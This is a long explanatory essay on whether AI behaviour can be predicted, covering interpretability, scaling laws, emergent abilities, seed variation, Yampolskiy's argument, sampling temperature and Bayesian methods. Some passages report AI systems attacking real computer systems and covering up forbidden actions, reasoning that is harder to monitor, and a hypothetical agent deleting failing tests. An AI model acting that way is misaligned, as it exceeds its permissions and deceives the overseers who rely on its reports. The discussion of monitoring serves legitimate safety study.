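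Cammarata partly anticipates this objection, suggesting that a neuron with two or three meanings be treated as having one group of meanings, since the network may handle them as similar. He calls single meaning "almost the wrong question", and would rather ask what a neuron lets through to the rest of the network and what it blocks. That may well be a better way to think about neurons, but accepting it means conceding some of Nanda's point, because the share of neurons with "one main job" is hard to interpret if that job can be a group of several.

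Nanda also doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete picture by studying neurons one at a time, because they act in combination. This objection would hold even if every label were correct. Hindustan Times gives the fanciful example of a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons but about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and most of what a network does presumably involves many more than two at once.

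Cammarata, by contrast, thinks a whole network may turn out to be easier to understand than a few chosen parts, because each neuron that researchers understand narrows down what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. He also argues that larger models help because their neurons are narrower and easier to recognise. The 2023 study's method worked less well on larger models, but that may have been a limitation of GPT-4. The crossword argument is plausible, though he calls it highly speculative that this might be most of what interpretability needs. The evidence so far is about individual neurons, and it doesn't show that putting them together explains what a large model does.

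### Explaining one answer

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that when a generative model summarizes a financial document, nobody knows "at a specific or precise level" why it chooses certain words over others. His description usually holds, but researchers can sometimes explain more about why a model gave a particular answer.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025), the subject of the primer *Tracing Thought in Language Models*, describes how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin", and features for Texas were active along the way. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than a feature's label alone, because it shows that the model used the intermediate step.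 But the researchers got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they did the tracing in a more readable substitute for the model, which doesn't always work the way the original does.

Companies increasingly need explanations of this kind after something has gone wrong. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Anthropic's interpretability team has put a lot of work into investigating such cases, which often requires finding out what the model was "thinking" or what in the situation led it to act. Explaining one incident can help developers find a cause, but it doesn't let them predict how often the same thing will happen in new situations.

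### Predicting what a model will do next

Researchers can use the labels from 2023 to predict how strongly a neuron will fire on a given text. Predicting the model's behaviour is much harder, and there is little evidence that researchers can do it by studying the parts of a large model. Amodei argued in the same essay that developers can't meaningfully predict harmful behaviour without understanding the mechanisms behind it. Even if he is right, understanding only some of the mechanisms may not be enough to predict that behaviour.

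Two of the leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In December 2025, Nanda's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI, and that it would measure its progress by experiment. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, one influence on Nanda was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested.

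Anthropic's team described a similar shift on 3 December 2026, seven weeks after Cammarata's essay. The team's main goal had been to break networks down into interpretable components and describe how these interact. Lindsey writes that producing a complete description this way has proven difficult, and that the team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team is also studying models at other levels of detail.

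Part of the reason is that the easiest way to monitor a model is getting less reliable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of trouble. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Some of the monitors it runs on models in use are already based on tools that translate this activity into text, though Lindsey doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

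Such a monitor can be valuable even though it can't predict which requests will cause a harmful action. It reads the model's activity while the model is already working on a request, perhaps early enough to stop such an action. Lindsey wants interpretability to help anticipate how training will affect a model's behaviour, but says the team needs this ability and doesn't yet have it. For now, Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

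## Predicting behaviour without understanding the mechanism

Developers already forecast a large model's average error, or loss, before they train it, without knowing what any of its neurons will mean. The loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 5% gives 3.00.

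### Scaling laws

Averaged over a large body of text, the loss falls in a regular way as models grow and train for longer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form of this regularity, which researchers call a scaling law:

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

Here C is the amount of computation used in training, though it can also stand for the number of parameters or the amount of data. L∞ is a lower limit that the loss approaches but never reaches, and A and α are positive numbers that researchers fit to their measurements.

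Suppose a developer trains three small models with 1, 10 and 100 units of computation and measures losses of 3.50, 3.10 and 2.78. The first tenfold increase cut the loss by 0.40, and the second cut it by 0.32, or 80% as much. Under the law, each tenfold increase brings 80% of the previous improvement, so the next two cuts should be 0.256 and 0.205. A model trained with 10,000 units should therefore have a loss of about 2.32. (The floor here is 1.50 and α is about 0.097.) This improvement is small for a hundredfold increase in computation, but the developer can predict it before training the larger model.

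Forecasts of this kind can be very accurate. In particle physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to small runs and tested it on five models trained afterwards, using up to 113 times as much computation as the largest run in the fit. All five losses were within 0.7% of the forecast. For language models, *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports a typical error of 0.0056 on models with 1.7 billion parameters that were not used in the fit.

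But the law is only a pattern in past measurements, and it can fail. When *InfoLaw* (2026) fitted a traditional law to models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, the law overestimated how well larger models would perform. A law's reliability also depends on how carefully researchers choose the settings for each training run, such as how far to move the parameters at each step. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues couldn't find a reliable law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, but they found an accurate one with 256. They also note that the two most influential studies of scaling, from 2020 and 2022, contradicted each other on whether parameters should grow faster than data. Developers who followed the 2020 advice trained their models on too little text.

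### Sudden abilities

Even a perfect forecast of a model's average loss is little help in predicting any particular ability. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, a model with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than single days.

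A model could learn to add without any visible change in its average loss curve. If one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and the model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0, its average loss falls by only 0.00005, which is about a hundredth of the forecasting error in the OpenEuroLLM study.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. One of its examples is Word in Context, a test of word meaning. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when shown a single example, and its developers suspected that its design or training objective was to blame. They couldn't tell from this failure that more scale would fix the problem, but Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same general design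 and 540 billion parameters.

The best-known reply came from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that researchers create many of these jumps by scoring answers harshly. If a task has L steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and the answer counts only when every step is right, then the chance of success is roughly p^L. For a task with ten steps:

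| Chance that one step succeeds | Average number of steps right | Chance that the whole task succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.35 |
| 0.97 | 9.7 | 0.74 |

From the second row to the last, the model gets steadily better at single steps, while its score on the whole task rises almost sevenfold. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, as in the top row, has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, so researchers may conclude that it lacks the ability.

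Schaeffer and his co-authors checked both effects on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the same outputs showed smooth improvement with model size. When they added more test questions, they found that even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scores, exact match and multiple choice, neither of which gives partial credit.

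This explains how a smooth improvement can look like a jump, but anyone who needs the whole task done still experiences the jump. Someone attempting a ten-step cyberattack gains little from a model that gets eight steps right on average. The explanation does help forecasters, who can measure the per-step success rate p on small models, extend its trend and raise the result to the tenth power. But this magnifies small errors in p. If they forecast 0.90 and the true value is 0.95, they will expect the task to succeed 35% of the time when the actual rate is 60%. The formula also assumes that steps fail independently, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge isn't true.

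### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Later work suggests that harsh scoring can explain the sudden jumps in some abilities but not in all. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, question whether counting wrong tokens measures arithmetic at all. A model that adds 4237 and 5487 and answers 2724 instead of 9724 has only one token wrong, yet it is off by 7,000. Their survey also describes experiments in which jumps still appeared under gentler scoring. Du and colleagues scored models on the probability they gave to the correct option and still found that performance stayed near chance until the training loss fell below a threshold. Gu and colleagues found abrupt changes in how well models memorized invented biographies, even when they measured the loss itself.

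By contrast, Sun and Wang, in the same survey, compared thousands of models from a public leaderboard on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp jump on any of them, though progress was uneven and sometimes reversed. However, a jump that occurs at a different size in each model family would look gradual in the pooled data. By November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* concluded that the choice of score explains some reported jumps, while others appear in continuous measures and within single training runs.

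Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that accepts part of both views. They trained hundreds of small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random training seed. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that had not, and the split remained under a continuous score. The share of successful models rose gradually with size.

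Researchers usually train only one model at each size, which can make a gradual rise in the chance of success look like a sudden jump. Suppose that chance is 20% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 80% for a large one. With one model at each size, there is a 64% chance that the small model fails and the large one succeeds, as if the ability had switched on at a definite size. The switch is equally likely to appear at the medium or the large size.

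The same thing happens in small language models trained on ordinary text. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, on a task that required repeating part of a sequence. All ten models learned the task at each of the two largest sizes, but some of the smaller models never did, and the timing varied from run to run. The ability appeared as particular attention patterns formed. When the researchers copied those patterns into a version of the model saved just before it learned the task, most of the ability appeared early. The mechanism is therefore partly known, but nobody can use it to predict when a given run will acquire the ability.

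Some abilities are easier to forecast than others. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the others, scores jumped, fell, fluctuated or showed no trend. Some forecasts are much better. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a study of 25 collections of training text in which small models, using 0.01% of the target computation, made results on five benchmarks more than 80% predictable, provided the researchers used continuous scores. These forecasts help a developer choose between training datasets but are less useful for abilities that nobody has thought to test.

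### One recipe, many models

The seed matters because the parameters start at random values and the program shuffles the training examples. The hardware also adds tiny differences, because some fast numerical routines don't give exactly the same result every time.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, separated these causes. For each cause, they trained a small image-recognition network 100 times on 50,000 pictures in ten categories, varying only that cause. Accuracy stayed close to 90%, but two networks that differed only in their initial weights disagreed on 10.7% of the test images. The rate was 10.6% for data order and 10.5% for hardware noise alone. Each network is wrong on about 10% of images, so two networks must disagree on more than half of the images that at least one of them gets wrong.

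Surprisingly, hardware noise matters as much as starting from entirely different weights. To find out why, the researchers changed a single initial weight by the smallest amount the computer could store, and the resulting networks disagreed on 10.6% of images. In one example, the accuracies of the original and altered networks differed by 10 percentage points after three passes through the data but were almost equal by the end of training. Training amplifies even tiny differences, so the size of the initial difference hardly matters.

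These networks were tiny by current standards, but language models show a similar pattern, with average results that vary little between training runs and individual answers that vary far more. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss of a 300-million-parameter model varied by about 0.008 when researchers changed only the initial weights, and by about 0.007 when they changed only the data order. Three versions of a 3-billion-parameter model scored 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on average in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026). Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues compared 50 training runs in *PolyPythias* (2025) and found that agreement between models of the same size was only about halfway between chance and perfect. On questions with four equally popular options, that would mean giving the same answer 62.5% of the time.

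Larger models trained with different random seeds may end up more alike than smaller ones. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of larger models drifted apart early in training and then slowly came back together, while those of smaller models stayed apart. Nobody trains a model with trillions of parameters dozens of times, so it is unknown how much variation remains at that size.

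Models that perform alike on ordinary tests can differ when a developer trains them further. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small transformers, differing only in their seeds, on statements about the distances and other geometric relations between 5,175 cities, without providing the cities' coordinates. They then trained each model to calculate angles between lines that join cities, using examples drawn entirely from the Americas or entirely from the rest of the world. Most models learned these examples well. On questions that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, even though the models' losses before this further training had all been within 5% of one another.

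In this artificial setting, the models' losses, or average errors, were almost useless for predicting which would generalize best. Of the 27 models with the lowest loss, only 2 were among the 15 that generalized best, about what chance would give. Neither the initial weights nor the data order alone explained success, because weights that did well with one ordering did no better than others with a different one. A simple measurement of the models' internal activity before the new training was a better predictor. The tenth of models it ranked highest included 7 of the best 15.

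Variation between random seeds limits how well developers can predict the behaviour of models they haven't trained yet, including the next version of a familiar one. They can still test a finished model, but the results are weaker evidence about another model trained from the same recipe, particularly on tasks unlike those in training.

### Yampolskiy's argument

Some researchers think there is a limit that no amount of testing or measurement could remove. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than they are, even if they know its final goals. The proof is short:

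1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

Someone can predict a system's decisions without being as intelligent as the system. Suppose a beginner at chess has an exact copy of a champion program, with the same settings and random seed. By entering each position into the copy, the beginner can find out the champion's next move before it plays. The beginner could also win games by playing the copy's moves, but would be no better at chess without the copy.

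One could reply that the prediction comes from the copy. The claim then holds only for people without a copy, which makes it much weaker, because developers have copies of their own models. The champion's moves may still be unpredictable under the definition used so far, which requires a forecast before anyone runs the model on the input. But running a copy can reveal the moves before they have any effect, and that may be enough for safety.

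An agent that browses the web or talks to people reacts to what it finds, so a copy can predict its behaviour only if it receives the same inputs in the same order, and the developer often doesn't know what those will be. A copy may also need as much time and computation as the original. Yampolskiy cites theoretical results such as Rice's theorem, which shows that no single method can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. People may still be able to predict a particular program's behaviour, as they can with the sorted directory described earlier.

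The proof is also about predicting exact actions, but many useful forecasts only need to predict outcomes. The developers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, didn't know which moves it would choose, but they could predict that it would try to win. Yampolskiy accepts this and says statistical predictions can still beat chance. For example, a scaling law with three fitted numbers can forecast a model's average loss, even though nobody could reproduce the model's individual predictions by hand.

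*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* tries to strengthen the proof by replacing intelligence with the quality of an agent's model of the world. A smarter agent has a better model, so a less intelligent predictor would have to capture a model better than its own. The essay argues that a simpler or faster predictor is unlikely to make up for this, because training also pushes smart agents towards speed and simplicity. However, predicting one action may not require the agent's whole model of the world. A weak chess player can often tell that a grandmaster will recapture after losing a queen, without being able to follow the rest of the plan.

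The essay is more persuasive about goals. People can forecast the outcome of a chess game because they know the program's goal and the rules limit what else it can affect. Developers can't currently be sure what goal a trained agent has learned, and the essay argues that they need to know it more precisely as agents become more capable, because a capable agent pursues a slightly wrong goal further. Even when developers know the goal, they may not be able to predict the side effects. A developer might correctly forecast that an agent will get a program to pass all its tests, without knowing whether it will repair the program or delete the failing tests.

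## Random choice of words during generation

A developer with an exact copy of a model can predict its answer only if the copy makes the same random choices. The parameters stay fixed while the model writes, although some Bayesian methods also draw them at random. The randomness comes only from how the program picks each token, and whoever runs the model can increase it, reduce it or switch it off.

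### Temperature

The main control is the temperature, T. The program divides every logit by T before it applies softmax:

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / (e^(z_1/T) + e^(z_2/T) + … + e^(z_n/T))

In the earlier example, "The cat sat on the" had three possible continuations with logits of 2, 1 and 0. A temperature of 0.5 turns these into 4, 2 and 0, which widens the gaps between them. A temperature of 2 turns them into 1, 0.5 and 0.

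| Temperature | "mat" | "sofa" | "roof" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

"Mat" remains the most likely word at every temperature. As T approaches zero, its probability approaches 1, which is why greedy decoding is also called "temperature zero". Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* warns that answers can still vary a little at this setting.

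### Cutting off unlikely tokens

In a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, many would be absurd in any given place. Suppose 150,000 of them each have a probability of one in ten million. The model then has a 1.5% chance of picking one of these tokens at each step, and a 95% chance of picking at least one in a 200-token answer. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) called this part of the distribution an "unreliable tail" and proposed nucleus sampling, also known as top-p sampling, to remove it.

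Raschka (2024), in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, compares top-p sampling with a simpler method, top-k sampling. With top-k, the program keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. If k is 2, "roof" drops out, "mat" rises to 73% and "sofa" to 27%. With top-p, the program goes down the list from the most probable token until the total probability reaches a threshold p. A threshold of 0.9 also keeps "mat" and "sofa", whose original probabilities add up to 91%, while 0.95 keeps all three. Top-k always keeps the same number of tokens, but top-p might keep one after "The capital of France is" and might keep dozens after "My favourite animal is the".

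Developers can combine these settings, and the order in which a program applies them affects which words it produces. Google Cloud describes applying top-k first, then top-p, then temperature. With a top-p threshold of 0.9 and a temperature of 2, a program using this order would never produce "roof", while one that applied temperature first would produce it 19% of the time.

### What a seed fixes

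To choose a word, the program takes a number between 0 and 1 from a pseudo-random generator. At a temperature of 1, numbers up to 0.67 select "mat", numbers from 0.67 to 0.91 select "sofa", and higher numbers select "roof". If the seed makes the first number 0.70, the program picks "sofa", and it will do so again whenever someone repeats the request with the same seed and probabilities.

If the user lowers the temperature to 0.5, "mat" covers the range from 0 to 0.87, so the same random number, 0.70, now selects "mat". Google Cloud uses a random seed by default. If the user fixes the seed and changes nothing else, Google Cloud promises only a "best effort" to repeat an answer. It warns that changing the model or its settings can change the answer even with the same seed.

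Someone who knows the seed still can't tell the answer in advance. They may know that the next random number is 0.70, but they have to run the forward pass to find out which token that number selects.

### Why whole answers rarely repeat

Two runs with different seeds agree on a token if both pick "mat", both pick "sofa" or both pick "roof". The probability that they agree is the sum of the squared token probabilities, which is about 0.51 at a temperature of 1, 0.77 at 0.5 and 0.39 at 2.

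Most tokens in an ordinary answer are easier to guess than the last word of the cat sentence. Suppose that at every step one token has a probability of 97.4% and a single rival has the rest. Two runs then choose the same token with a probability of about 0.95 at each step. The chance that two 200-token answers are identical is 0.95^200, or about 0.00004, and more than half of all pairs diverge by the 14th token.

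A user can't tell from how often an answer repeats exactly how much a lower temperature would help. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens, and two runs agree on each with probability 0.95. The whole answer then repeats about 0.004% of the time. Real text mixes near-certain tokens with genuine choices, and an answer with 180 certain tokens and 20 choices, on each of which two runs agree with probability 0.6, repeats about as often. If every uncertain choice is between two tokens, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of an exact repeat to 76% for the first answer but only 0.7% for the second.

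Once two runs choose different words, the probabilities for their next words also differ. If one run has produced "The cat sat on the mat" and the other "The cat sat on the roof", the second is much more likely to continue with "and couldn't get down".

A model can give the same answer in different words. Asked for 17 times 6, it might write "The answer is 102" or "17 × 6 = 102", which differ from the first token. Suppose it has 1,000 equally likely replies, of which 990 give 102 and 10 give the same wrong number. Two runs will use identical words 0.1% of the time but give the same number 98% of the time. For an agent, a small difference in wording can change what it does, such as which file it opens first, and that may lead it to make a different repair.

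### Why developers want randomness

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* found that methods that seek the most probable continuation often produce writing that is bland, incoherent or stuck in a loop. A biased coin shows why the most probable text is unusual. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, yet that sequence comes up only about once in 38,000 attempts. A typical sequence has around ten tails. Human writing likewise contains some less expected words, and greedy decoding excludes every word that the model doesn't rank as most probable.

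*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) measured repetition by counting n-grams, or short runs of tokens, that recurred within a text. In text that a transformer wrote with greedy decoding, 43% of n-grams were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. The model's top choices for the next token also included roughly 40% fewer distinct tokens than the human text. Top-k and top-p sampling also produced repetition under some settings, but greedy decoding produced the most.

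Researchers disagree about where the loops come from. One explanation is that once a phrase has appeared, it becomes more likely to appear again. If each token that continues a loop has a probability of 0.9, greedy decoding always takes it and never leaves the loop, while sampling has an 88% chance of leaving within 20 tokens. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) instead points to the training data, and found that the proportion of repeated words in it had a significant influence. If the training data is the main cause, sampling hides a fault that developers could reduce in training.

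These experiments used small, old models, but newer models can still have the problem. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* warns that a temperature below 1.0 may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. Lowering the temperature to make answers more dependable may therefore make them worse on hard problems.

**Exploration during training.** In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes the better ones more likely. This works only if the attempts differ. If a model solves a problem in 10% of its sampled attempts, a batch of 16 has an 81% chance of containing at least one success, which training can then reinforce. Sixteen identical greedy answers would all get the same score, so there would be no better attempt to reinforce.

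Sampling lets developers draw many answers to one question and keep the most common, a method called self-consistency. Suppose each attempt at a yes-or-no question is right with probability 0.6. A majority of 5 attempts is right 68% of the time, a majority of 25 is right 85% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time. Voting also makes the result more repeatable, since two single attempts agree 52% of the time and two majority votes of 25 attempts each agree 74% of the time.

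By the same arithmetic, majority voting lowers accuracy when the model is usually wrong. If each attempt is right with probability 0.4, a majority of 25 attempts is right only 15% of the time. Voting can still work on open questions, because the wrong answers may be scattered. If 40% of attempts give the right number and the other 60% are split evenly among six wrong ones, the right number will usually win. But voting only amplifies the model's most common answer, so when the model makes the same mistake most of the time, adding votes makes that mistake more likely to win.

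### Who can still set the temperature

Advice to "turn the temperature down" is now out of date for many leading models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless they have switched off the model's reasoning, which two of the models it covers don't allow. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells them to omit temperature, top-p and top-k, and warns that some values cause an error. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), the same settings can cause errors on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 evidently still accepts them, since the notes warn that its text may lack the company's watermark if a user changes them.

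Google ignores all three settings on Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and announced that later generations would return an error if developers used them. Google Cloud's checklist for Gemini 4 tells developers to remove the settings and says that each Gemini 3 model "manages its own sampling for optimal results".

People who download a model's weights and run it on their own machines can choose its sampling settings, even when the developer's own service restricts them. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, temperature has no effect while a model is reasoning on the company's service. The Chinese version of DeepSeek's instructions adds that its Flash model accepts a top-p between 0.95 and 1 in that mode and treats anything lower as 0.95. For people running DeepSeek V4 Pro themselves, vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a guide to using the model with a popular open-source program, recommends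 a temperature of 1.0. A sample request from the chipmaker NVIDIA, which also hosts the model, sets the temperature, top-p and a seed.

| Model | Can users set the temperature? |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic says to omit it |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | No, the service ignores it |
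| Gemini 4 | Google says to remove it |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, on DeepSeek's service | Not while it is reasoning |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, on the user's own machine | Yes |

Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores a temperature setting of zero and replies normally instead of returning an error, so a developer may wrongly conclude that the random choice is off. Google suggests writing explicit rules into the model's instructions to make its answers more consistent. Such rules can make some answers much less likely, but the program still draws at random from the answers that are still possible.

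### Does sampling make a model unpredictable?

Sampling makes a single answer unpredictable, like a roll of a die. The odds are much easier to determine because, for a given model, prompt and settings, they stay the same from run to run, apart from small rounding effects. Users can't always see the odds for the next token, because OpenAI withholds token probabilities while a GPT-6 model is reasoning.

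Three plausible tokens at each of 200 steps allow more than 10^95 complete answers, so nobody can list the probability of each one. A developer can still estimate the probability of a particular kind of answer by running the same prompt many times. If 30 answers out of 1,000 contain an invented citation, the true rate is probably between 2% and 4%. The developer can then forecast that roughly 200 to 400 of the next 10,000 answers to that prompt will contain one, but can't predict which. Rare faults need more runs, because a developer who sees none in 1,000 still can't rule out a rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 faulty answers per million requests.

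These estimates apply to one prompt. Another prompt has different odds, and a developer who hasn't tried it may have little idea what they are. This uncertainty about new prompts would remain under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. If sampled answers to a prompt contain invented citations 3% of the time, the greedy answer may still contain one, and the developer has to run the prompt to find out.

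Greedy decoding doesn't necessarily give the answer a model would produce most often under sampling. Suppose an answer can open with one of three tokens. The first has a 40% probability and always leads to a wrong answer, while the other two have 30% each and always lead to the right one. Greedy decoding always picks the first token, so it is always wrong, even though sampling would give the right answer 60% of the time.

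## Bayesian sampling and answers that differ between runs

Some Bayesian methods draw a model's parameters at random, so two runs on the same input can use slightly different models. Ordinary chatbots don't do this. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a standard model predicts from one set of trained parameters, while a Bayesian model combines predictions from many sets. Bayesian sampling can make a decision change from run to run, but its purpose is to show how uncertain a model is, which may make the model's errors easier to predict.

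### Averaging over every plausible model

Training normally ends with one setting of the parameters, although many other settings might fit the data about as well. Bayesian inference keeps all of them and gives each a probability, using Bayes' rule:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) × p(θ) / p(D)

Here θ is a complete setting of the parameters and D is the training data. The prior, p(θ), is the probability of that setting before anyone looks at the data. The likelihood, p(D | θ), is the probability of the data under that setting. The posterior distribution, p(θ | D), gives the probability of each setting in light of the data. The evidence, p(D), is the sum of prior times likelihood over every possible setting. Dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities sum to 1.

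Suppose a spam filter has a single parameter, the probability that an email containing the word "prize" is spam. For simplicity, suppose it can only be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and that all three values are equally probable at the start. Three emails containing "prize" then arrive. The first two are spam and the third is not.

| Setting | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1/3 | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 | 0.11 |
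| 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 1/3 | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 | 0.45 |

A filter that kept only the most probable setting would give the next "prize" email an 80% chance of being spam. The Bayesian filter averages the predictions of all the settings, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and gets 60%, which seems more sensible after only three emails.

This filter needs a sum of three terms. If each parameter could take just ten values, a model with two parameters would need 100 terms, and the larger BERT, with 340 million parameters, would need 10^340,000,000. Each term would also require a pass through all the training data. Real parameters vary continuously, which turns the sum into an integral, and for a large network nobody has a formula that solves it. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, name the evidence term as the key difficulty for this reason.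 Practical methods therefore average the predictions of a limited number of settings, θ_1 to θ_S, drawn from the posterior or from something close to it:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/S) × [p(y | x, θ_1) + … + p(y | x, θ_S)]

### How to draw a model

Markov chain Monte Carlo is a family of methods that wander from one setting to the next, visiting each in proportion to its posterior probability in the long run. The simplest is the Metropolis method. If the spam filter's chain is currently at 0.8, one step goes as follows:

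1. The program picks one of the other two settings at random as a proposal, say 0.2.
2. It divides prior times likelihood for the proposal by the same product for the current setting. The priors are equal, so the ratio is 0.032 / 0.128 = 0.25.
3. If the ratio were 1 or more, the chain would move. As it is lower, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the chain moves only if that number is below 0.25.
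4. The number turns out to be 0.61, so the chain stays at 0.8 and the program records 0.8 a second time.

After many steps, about 11% of the records will be 0.2, as in the table. The program never had to compute the evidence, because it would appear in both the top and bottom of the ratio and cancel. According to *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), this is why such methods suit Bayesian posteriors, where everything except the evidence is usually easy to compute.

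In a network with millions of parameters, a random jump nearly always lands on a much worse setting, so the chain hardly moves. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo instead follows the slope of the posterior to find distant settings that are still plausible. Each proposal needs thousands of calculations, each using the whole training set.

Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, found a cheaper method by adding noise to ordinary training. Their update is

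change in θ = (ε/2) × [slope of log p(θ) + (N/n) × sum of the slopes of log p(x_i | θ) over the batch] + noise

where N is the number of training examples, n is the number in the current batch, and ε is the step size. The noise is a normally distributed random number with variance ε. Early on, the data dominate and the parameters improve as they would in ordinary training. The program then gradually reduces the step size. Cutting ε by a factor of 100 makes the push from the data 100 times weaker but the typical noise only 10 times weaker, so the parameters end up wandering among plausible settings and don't settle on the best one. Welling and Teh leave out the accept-or-reject test, because the share of steps it would reject approaches zero as the steps shrink. Small steps also explore slowly, however, and they concede that the method is "not a silver bullet".

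Two other methods, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles, need no chain. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step of training, and programs normally stop doing this when they make predictions. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) leave it on, run the same input through the network several times with different neurons off each time, and average the results. They show that this approximates Bayesian inference in a related statistical model. In a deep ensemble, developers train several networks from different random starting weights and average their predictions. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) presented this as a non-Bayesian alternative, and Sommer and Rügamer consider such ensembles a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases.

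The methods differ in when the random choices happen, and this determines whether a user who repeats a request can get a different prediction.

| Method | Random choices | Can a repeated prediction change? |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | Proposals and accept-or-reject tests | Not if the program saved its draws and uses the same ones |
| Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics | Batches and added noise | Not if the program saved its draws and uses the same ones |
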